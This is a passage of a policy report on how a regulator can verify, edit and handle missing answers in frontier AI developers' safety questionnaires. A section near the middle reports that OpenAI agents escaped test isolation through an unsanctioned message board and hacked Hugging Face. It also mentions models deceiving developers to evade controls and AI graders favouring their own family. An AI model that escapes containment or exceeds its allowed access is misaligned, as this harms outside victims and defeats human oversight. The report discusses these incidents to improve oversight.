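| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 (about the rate in Gujarat) | 19% |
| 11 | 34% |

In the first example, with the full European fine, checking two answers would be enough to make the lie unprofitable. With a fine a tenth as large, the regulator would need to check 11. Both numbers are small for a regulator with a dozen respondents, and a company with several false answers is easier to catch. But this assumes that auditors always recognise a false answer, which is optimistic, especially for anything more complicated than a count.

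**Outside testing** works for answers that somebody can reproduce. If a developer reports that its model solved 68 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, an evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can commission such evaluations and demand access to a model, including its source code. But the unit responsible is small, and there are few independent evaluators to hire. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

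Testers can also check an answer about security by trying to steal the model's weights. Success disproves a claim that only 60 people can copy them, but failure proves much less, because a hostile government might try for a year while the testers had two weeks.

**Interviews** are the best way to find out whether a written procedure describes what people do. Palisade Research proposed to the Commerce Department in 2024 that officials interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a staff list so that the company couldn't pick its best spokesmen. If one employee in ten on the relevant teams knows that an answer is false, five interviews would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one employee who knows, and twenty would have an 88 per cent chance. That employee must also be willing to say so, perhaps with a company lawyer present.

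Interviewers shouldn't treat every contradiction as evidence of a lie. Management scores from pairs of managers at the same factory had a correlation of only about 0.5, though the managers had no reason to deceive anyone. If two engineers disagree about whether anyone reviews an alert, the regulator should look at the alert log.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal what an auditor wouldn't think to look for. Palisade Research also wanted employees to have a protected or anonymous channel for reporting that their company had misled the government, or for raising other concerns about safety and national security. Each company would have to state that its employees knew about the channel and that no confidentiality agreement stopped them from using it. IAPS wanted a similar channel for third parties, which could include contractors and outside testers. SB 53 extends legal protection for whistleblowers,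 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

None of these channels works well if employees don't know what their company told the regulator. An engineer who knows that 60 people have access can't object if she never sees that the company answered "49". The developer should therefore have to show each answer to the people whose work it describes or, if the answer is sensitive, at least to those on the security team.

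A whistleblower may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the company should get a chance to respond. In October 2026, a British parliamentary committee publicly heard evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and put it straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

**Public and supplier data** can check answers about computing power. Suppose a developer reports no training run above 10^26 operations, but a cloud provider's records show that it rented 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is

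50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26.

The developer may have used this computing power for many small runs or for serving customers, so the figure is a reason to ask the developer for an explanation but doesn't prove that its answer was false. The regulator can also compare a developer's answers to California, New York and the AI Office about the same quarter, though matching answers may come from the same inaccurate spreadsheet.

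### Answers that nobody can verify

Some answers can't be verified by any of the seven methods. A company that a skilled thief has robbed may truthfully say, "We detected no thefts." The regulator can at least measure how informative that answer is by having testers stage thefts without warning the monitoring team. A report of no real thefts is fairly reassuring if the team catches nine out of ten staged thefts, but means very little if it catches only two.

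Nobody can verify in advance that a company will keep a promise to delay a dangerous model. But a regulator can check whether the company has kept similar promises, and whether the person responsible for stopping a release has ever stopped one.

No one can verify a sincere opinion, such as a developer's estimate of the chance that its model will escape human control. Separate interviews might show that the safety team's estimates are much higher than the published one. That would reveal a disagreement the company had left out, but not which estimate was right.

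### Trust, verification and secrecy

How much of this checking the law should require is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, defends the approach behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what they claim. This should produce evidence for better laws later, without fixing bad rules in place now. Carnegie's writers do not consider the job finished, and call for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives the reports, and one adviser OpenAI.)

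Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance and that the attorney general will have to depend on news reports, tips and suspicion. The group expects enforcement only for fairly egregious violations, and it wants any federal law to include third-party checks.

The critics are right that the text of SB 53 punishes false statements but doesn't assign anyone to look for them. They disagree with Carnegie less than it seems, because both start from the same report to California's governor, which called independent verification necessary. They differ mainly on whether California can add it during implementation. The state can hire technical staff and read the filings closely, but without a power to inspect, it could not force a developer to show it the access log.

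The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The report notes that this doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A power to demand access would fix the first problem in principle, but it would be harder to use against developers based in the United States or China, as most of the leading ones are.

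An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further and place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who is there every day could see an access list before anyone edited it. But examiners who spend years with the same company may come to share its views, as an auditor might with a regular client.

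Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision. Such a body could probably hire better engineers than a government can. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a regulator should ask who would choose the body's testers, who would pay them, and who would repeat a sample of their work.

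The strongest argument against more checking is that it could compromise secrecy and security. An inspector who learns how a developer protects its weights becomes a target for bribery, and an audit firm that works for three rivals may carry ideas between them. Lawmakers already accept part of this argument, since SB 53 allows redactions in published documents, as ZwillGen notes. These risks are reasons to choose inspectors carefully and keep records on the company's premises, but they don't justify preventing a cleared official from counting the names on a list.

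### Would a questionnaire have revealed the incidents of summer 2026?

In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, after getting round the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The chair of the Commons science committee summarised the incident in a letter to the government, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked what reporting requirements applied to such events and whether they were adequate.

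The quarterly form covering April to June would have described the company before the attack, and the next would have arrived in October, long after the news. Incident reports are faster, but the event might not have qualified for one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what counts in California. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts even without injury, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The message board might meet that description, and the company would be the first to decide whether it did.

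A good questionnaire might still have revealed the conditions that made the incident possible. The regulator could have asked how many agents ran in tests that were meant to be isolated, when staff last tried to break that isolation, and whether agents had ever found a way to communicate. An answer of "never tested" in April would have given the regulator a reason to act. But if the company wrongly believed that its agents were isolated, only someone who tested the isolation could have found the mistake. The company would have answered that the agents were isolated, and its head of security could have signed the form in good conscience.

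The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI who could raise the alarm. When agents break rules on a developer's own computers, outsiders may never hear of it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A regulator could ask which safeguards were active on each internal model, and on which dates. To check the answer, it would need the configuration records and a few engineers who were free to talk.

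## What should a regulator do with missing or contradictory answers?

A regulator can find some wrong answers without an inspector, because they contradict something else on the form. Before using any data, statistical offices check answers for impossible, inconsistent or implausible values and resolve them, which they call *editing*. Each check is an *edit*. A blank on an otherwise completed form is *item nonresponse*, and replacing a missing or rejected answer with an estimate is *imputation*. A regulator that judges a dozen companies one at a time can copy most of these checks but should impute very little.

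### Checks on a completed form

The developer in the specimen block ran a 400-item hacking test with ten attempts at each item. Its answers illustrate the main kinds of edit.

| Kind of edit | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the form allows the value | Attempts per item must be a whole number above zero |
| Balance | Whether the parts add up to the total | Correct, wrong, refused and struck-out attempts must come to 400 × 10 = 4,000 |
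| Ratio | Whether two answers are in plausible proportion | 14 human testers spent up to 4 hours on each of 280 items, so at most 80 hours each on average |
| Comparison with the last period | Whether a value changed too much or too little | The reference model succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts, and should do about as well on the same test next quarter |

A figure that changes too little can be as suspicious as one that jumps. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) describes a check that the US Department of Agriculture ran on slaughterhouse reports. The number of hogs might barely change from week to week, but their total weight should vary at random, so a total that hardly moved suggested somebody had copied an earlier form. An AI regulator could run the same check on the number of blocked attempts to transfer model weights. The check would be less useful for the number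 of people with access, which can really stay at 60 for months.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization distinguishes *hard edits*, which identify errors, from *soft edits*, which identify suspicious values worth investigating. A hard edit usually blocks submission, while a soft one prompts the respondent for an explanation. American mortgage lenders face both when they report their loans to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications*, a lender must correct a wrongly formatted telephone number before it can file. But if its tax number differs from last year's, or more than 10 per cent of its entries are for multifamily buildings, it can correct the data or confirm that they are accurate.

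Not every edit should be hard. If a form rejects a total of 40 because the parts add up to 50, a tired respondent may change whichever figure is easiest, and the regulator never learns that there was a problem. Anderson, Murphy and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a survey of school libraries for *Designing Edits for Electronic Economic Surveys and Censuses*. Many participants correctly entered a number above the form's limit, and when the error message displayed the limit, some changed their answers to fit it.

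Four of the six US Census Bureau surveys that Anderson and colleagues compared accepted forms that still failed some checks. The other two required businesses to resolve only one or a few key checks. The bureau preferred doubtful data to none, since a frustrated business might give up on the form. That risk is smaller when companies can be fined for not answering, but a doubtful figure with an explanation is still more useful than one that somebody adjusted to look consistent. Hard edits, which block submission, should therefore cover little more than formatting errors and blanks without a stated reason. Soft edits, which allow submission, should ask the company to explain its answer without suggesting a value.

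### Three figures that do not add up

When two figures contradict each other, the contradiction alone doesn't show which one is wrong. In 1976 the statisticians Fellegi and Holt proposed changing the fewest fields needed for the record to pass every check, and several national statistical offices later built this principle into their software.

Their paper, which the United Nations volume reprints, gives the example of a census record for a child under 15 who is married and is the spouse of the head of the household. The two edits are that anyone under 15 must be single and that anyone who isn't currently married can't be a spouse. The record fails only the first edit, but changing the marital status can't repair it, because every status except "married" fails the second. Together, the two edits imply a third, that nobody under 15 can be a spouse, and the record fails that one too. Age is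 the only field that appears in both failed edits, so changing the age alone repairs the record. Fellegi and Holt proved that once the software has derived all the implied edits, it can repair any record by changing a set of fields that includes at least one from each failed edit.

Now suppose a developer reports 40 safety tests, 15 with safeguards on and 35 with them off, after 48 tests last quarter. The parts add up to 50. There are three ways to repair the sum by changing one figure:

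| Figure changed | Share of tests with safeguards off |
|---|---|
| Total, from 40 to 50 | 70% |
| Safeguards on, from 15 to 5 | 87.5% |
| Safeguards off, from 35 to 25 | 62.5% |

Each repair changes one field, so the principle gives no reason to choose one over another. Last quarter's figure of 48 hardly helps. It is closer to 50 than to 40, but a company could easily run 17 per cent fewer tests from one quarter to the next.

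Additional consistency rules, or edits, can sometimes show which answer is wrong. The *Handbook on Design and Implementation of Business Surveys* (Willeboordse, 1997) gives the example of a firm that reports revenue of 200, costs of 125 and a surplus of 100. Costs and surplus should add up to revenue, the surplus should be at most 40 per cent of revenue, and costs should be at least half of it. Raising revenue to 225 leaves the surplus at 44 per cent, and lowering costs to 100 leaves it at 50 per cent. Of these changes, only cutting the surplus to 75 satisfies all three rules. A statistical office can set such limits because it has seen the accounts of thousands of firms, but a regulator has no similar basis for limiting the share of safety tests a developer reports running with safeguards off, because nobody knows what share is normal.

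A regulator can also give each field a *confidence weight*, so that the software changes the least trustworthy figures first. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* warns that the effects of adjusting these weights are generally hard to predict. The principle also assumes that a respondent is more likely to make one or two errors than several, but Statistics Canada's *Imputation* notes that this is not always true.

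A fourth possibility is that all three figures are right. If the developer ran ten of its 40 tests both ways, it would count those ten under each heading, and 15 and 35 would correctly add up to 50. In that case the mistake is in the edit, which requires the two counts to add up to 40. The regulator can't discover this by applying a rule for changing fields, so it has to ask the developer.

### Which answers to query first

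Statistics Canada found that often only 20 to 30 per cent of soft-edit warnings pointed to true errors, and that a few errors could account for most of the change in the results. *Selective editing* therefore focuses follow-up on the answers where an error would matter most. In the simplest version, staff score each doubtful answer by multiplying the likely size of the error by the firm's share of the published total. According to Willeboordse, Dutch and Canadian trade statisticians, who receive millions of records a month, start with the records that contribute most to abnormal-looking trade flows.

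A regulator should choose which answers to query first by how much an error could affect its decision. Suppose the law lets at most 50 people have access to a model's weights. One developer reports 49, but the true figure might be 60. Another reports 300, but the true figure might be 240. The regulator should query the first developer first, because the second is over the limit either way. A statistical office would start with the second because the possible error is larger.

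Staff also need to query answers that look too good. Willeboordse warns that correcting only large errors in one direction biases the results. If staff question only the alarming figures, companies will correct only the mistakes that made them look bad.

A regulator whose staff read every answer can use such scores to decide which answers to query first and how persistently to follow up. Selective editing also limits over-editing. Statistics Canada cautions that past a certain point, changing data to pass edit checks may introduce as many errors as it removes.

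### Using language models to check written answers

These edits don't work directly on free text. A company might write that its security team reviews the access log every day, then report elsewhere that somebody reviewed it on 12 of 91 days. A language model could look for such contradictions or sort descriptions of incidents into categories.

Even a fairly accurate model would raise many false alarms, because most answers are consistent. Suppose twelve developers each give 32 answers, and 20 of the 384 contradict something else on the form. A model that catches 90 per cent of the contradictions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other answers would find 18 real contradictions and raise about 36 false alarms. Only a third of its warnings would be right, close to the rate for ordinary soft edits.

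The regulator should measure these error rates on its own forms before it relies on a model. Two people could code 100 answers independently, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the model's coding. If the model got 10 wrong, its error rate would be about 10 per cent, give or take 6 points. The rate may be much higher for some judgments, such as those about partly announced changes, on which Zhu and the AI models often disagreed.

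Other forms of machine learning can help rank queries. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025) used one in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* to choose which cases to review in a survey of household finances. Training such a score requires many past cases, which a regulator with a dozen respondents won't have for years.

Checking answers with language models is harder in this field because the best models come from the companies that fill in the form. AI graders may favour models from their own family, and a developer might use its own model to draft its answers. The regulator could use models from two different companies and have a person read every answer that either model flags, plus a random sample of the rest. It should not let any model change an answer.

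### Fourteen days to complete, seven to clarify

The 2024 Federal Register proposal gave companies 14 days to complete an unfinished filing, and this step would repeat until the filing was complete. Companies had seven days to clarify an answer and could ask for more time.

The proposal didn't mention contradictions. A form with the contradictory figures 40, 15 and 35 has no blanks, so it would presumably have come under the seven-day procedure. Seven days is enough to find a typing error, but perhaps not to recount tests from several teams' logs.

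The proposal also set no deadline for the department's own checks, so problems could have gone unresolved for a long time. Suppose a company notified the department on 15 April and received its questions on 20 April, with answers due on 20 May. If the department took two weeks to review each version, the first correction would be due on 17 June and the second on 15 July, the date of the next quarterly notification.

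A regulator could avoid this by committing to send all its queries in one list within, say, two weeks. Deadlines for replies could be short for simple mistakes and longer for anything that requires a recount. If the second reply doesn't resolve the problem, a call to the engineer who compiled the figure will probably achieve more than a third letter. Statistics Canada advises agencies not to overestimate respondents' ability to correct errors. If the company has no record of the figure, setting more deadlines will only produce a guess.

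### How statisticians fill a gap

After follow-up, some answers will still be missing. Suppose a developer doesn't say how many people can copy its weights, after reporting 60 last quarter. Statisticians have four main ways to estimate the number:

| Method | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous value | 60, as last quarter | Nothing has changed |
| Ratio | 66, because the other developers' counts rose by 10 per cent | The silent company changed in step with the others |
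| Similar donor | 90, copied from the developer closest in size | Companies of similar size give similar numbers of people access |
| Multiple imputation | 52, 66 and 95, drawn from a statistical model | The model fits silent companies as well as those that answered |

Multiple imputation fills in a missing answer with several plausible values, repeats the analysis with each one, and uses the differences between the results to measure the uncertainty. This is more honest than treating a single estimate as known, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the statistical model used to generate the values is wrong.

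All four methods depend on why the answer is missing. Willeboordse distinguishes three cases, using a pollution tax as an example. Firms may skip the question because they mistakenly think it doesn't apply to them, a mistake unrelated to how much tax they pay. Firms that emit a notorious chemical may skip it more often, but within that group the blanks are random, so the missing answers can still be estimated from similar firms that answered. Firms may also skip it because their tax bill is high, in which case estimates based on the firms that answered will be too low.

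Safety questions will often fall into the third case because developers that know their figures are bad have the most reason to stay silent, as the economic models of disclosure predict. If the developer left the field blank because it had just given access to 200 people, none of the estimates in the table would be close to the true number. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when the chance of an answer depends on the answer itself, the data can't determine the average without further assumptions.

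Estimating a missing answer from similar companies is harder when there are so few of them. In a survey of thousands of bakeries, a missing bakery has many close matches. But the AI developer closest in size to one that didn't answer may handle its model weights differently, for example by publishing them or keeping them on another company's computers. The National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018) describes how American business surveys can also fill gaps with tax data on receipts and payroll, but tax returns don't record who can copy a model.

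Ordinary quality ratings would not reveal whether the missing answers are the most important ones. A table in Statistics Canada's *Quality indicator interpretation* rates an estimate too unreliable to publish when the imputation rate reaches 60 per cent, but at 20 per cent an estimate can still be "very good". That may be reasonable for a large survey. If two of ten developers don't answer because they have the worst security, however, their answers matter more than those of the other eight.

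### Reporting what is known

A regulator can report every result consistent with the answers it received, instead of imputing the missing ones. Suppose it asks ten developers whether an outside team has tested their defences against theft this year. Eight answer, and six of them say yes. Imputing at the respondents' rate gives 6 ÷ 8 = 75 per cent, which is impossible with ten developers. The regulator knows only that the true share is 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on whether none, one or both of the silent developers would have said yes.

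The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as *partial identification*, in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that without any assumption about the missing answers, the range of possible values for a share is as wide as the proportion of answers missing, here 20 percentage points.

The method also works for numbers with a natural minimum and maximum. Suppose eight developers logged transfers of weights on an average of 80 of the quarter's 91 days, and two don't answer. The average for all ten lies between

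(8 × 80 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 64 and (8 × 80 + 2 × 91) ÷ 10 ≈ 82 days.

A count of people with access has no such maximum, although a company's total number of staff and contractors might provide one.

Even when such ranges are wide, they show how much a single figure would depend on assumptions. They can also be narrow. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies the method to estimates of regional public opinion, found narrow ranges in both of its applications. It suggests that political scientists may rarely use the method because they believe the ranges are too wide to be useful. Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a government wants to know whether most developers use outside testers, "60 to 80 per cent" means yes. If it plans to make such tests compulsory unless three-quarters of developers already arrange them, the regulator has to get the missing answers.

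Finding out why an answer is missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection. The people affected were plausibly as likely to be infected as anyone else, so only the other missing results needed the full range of possible values. A regulator may be able to work out the missing answer from the reason. If one of the two developers that didn't answer explains that it never hired a tester, the range narrows to between 60 and 70 per cent.

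### Five rules for missing and altered answers

*A regulator should never fill in a missing answer about one company's safety with an estimate.* The law can still attach consequences to silence, so that a company that leaves a blank isn't better off than one that admits a weakness. The regulator could fine the silent company, inspect it first, or treat it as over the limit until it replies. Its database should still record "no answer", because anyone who later finds "200" there will assume that the company reported it.

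A regulator should *impute missing answers only for totals*, and only when the missing company can't change them much. Suppose nine developers used 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity for training, and the tenth, which used 20 last year, doesn't answer. Carrying the old figure forward gives a total of 920. Even if the tenth company's use doubled, the total would be only about 2 per cent higher. If the regulator published the total for only the nine companies, readers would compare it with last year's total for ten and see a fall that may not have happened.

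*The regulator should flag every altered value.* Statistics Canada recommends recording which values are imputed and by which method. The flag should also record whether the company or the regulator made the change. Journalists and researchers tend to lose the flag when they copy a figure, so the regulator should alter as few values as possible.

A regulator should keep the original answer even after correcting it. Willeboordse recommends storing raw data because they show which questions confuse respondents and how much difference the editing made, and because they help settle later disputes. A company's lawyers may worry that the regulator is preserving evidence of an honest mistake. A safe harbour for prompt corrections would ease this worry, and the original also protects the company if an official introduced the error. A European regulator should also state these uses of the originals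 in its request, so that it doesn't have to delete them too early.

The regulator should publish the nonresponse rate for every question. Statistics Canada's *2021 Census Data Quality Guidelines* offer a precedent, since that census published nonresponse and imputation rates for each question. Companies may fill blanks with boilerplate to improve the rate, but the regulator can prevent this by also counting answers that its staff rejected as too vague. For questions about security weaknesses, it should publish the number of companies that didn't answer but not their names, because a thief might guess why a company left the question blank.

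### Corrections and changed definitions

A developer may discover an error only after the regulator has used its answers. Suppose developer E realises in November that its August figure of 49 left out the contractors and should have been 60. If it reports 60 from then on without correcting August, it will appear to have given 11 more people access. The form should therefore let developers correct earlier quarters. The CFPB's *2025 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* allows mortgage lenders to file again for a year they have already reported.

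Companies should report corrections as soon as they find them, but the regulator could publish revised totals on fixed dates, perhaps once a year, so that the public figures don't change constantly. A correction that puts a company over a legal limit can't wait for the next publication date.

The direction of the corrections is worth recording. If slips were equally likely to flatter or harm a company, the chance that at least eight of its nine corrections would make it look worse is

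(9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ ≈ 2 per cent.

This would suggest that the company's first answers tend to be too favourable. It wouldn't prove dishonesty, because people forget to count a group more easily than they invent one.

A change of definition causes a different problem, because earlier answers are no longer comparable with later ones. Suppose a form counts only employees, and a developer reports 40, 43 and 46 in three successive quarters. In the third quarter, the regulator changes the definition to include contractors but also asks the old question, and the new figure is 60. The regulator could multiply the earlier figures by 60 ÷ 46 to get about 52 and 56, but this assumes that the proportion of contractors was always the same. If the company hired all 14 contractors in the third quarter, the true figures for the first two quarters under the new definition were 40 and 43, and the adjustment would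 hide a sudden increase.

Scaling the old figures is therefore a form of imputation, so the rule against imputing facts about one company applies. If the company has kept its logs, it can recount the earlier quarters under the new definition. Otherwise the regulator should leave the old figures unchanged and mark where the definition changed.

Changes to the edits can also cause a break. If a soft edit becomes hard, companies may start adjusting figures they would previously have explained. The CFPB guide lists such changes in a version log. In the 2025 edition, for example, one check moved from the group that blocks a filing to the group that lenders can confirm. An AI regulator should keep a similar log, so that anyone who sees a sudden change in the answers can check whether the form changed in the same quarter.
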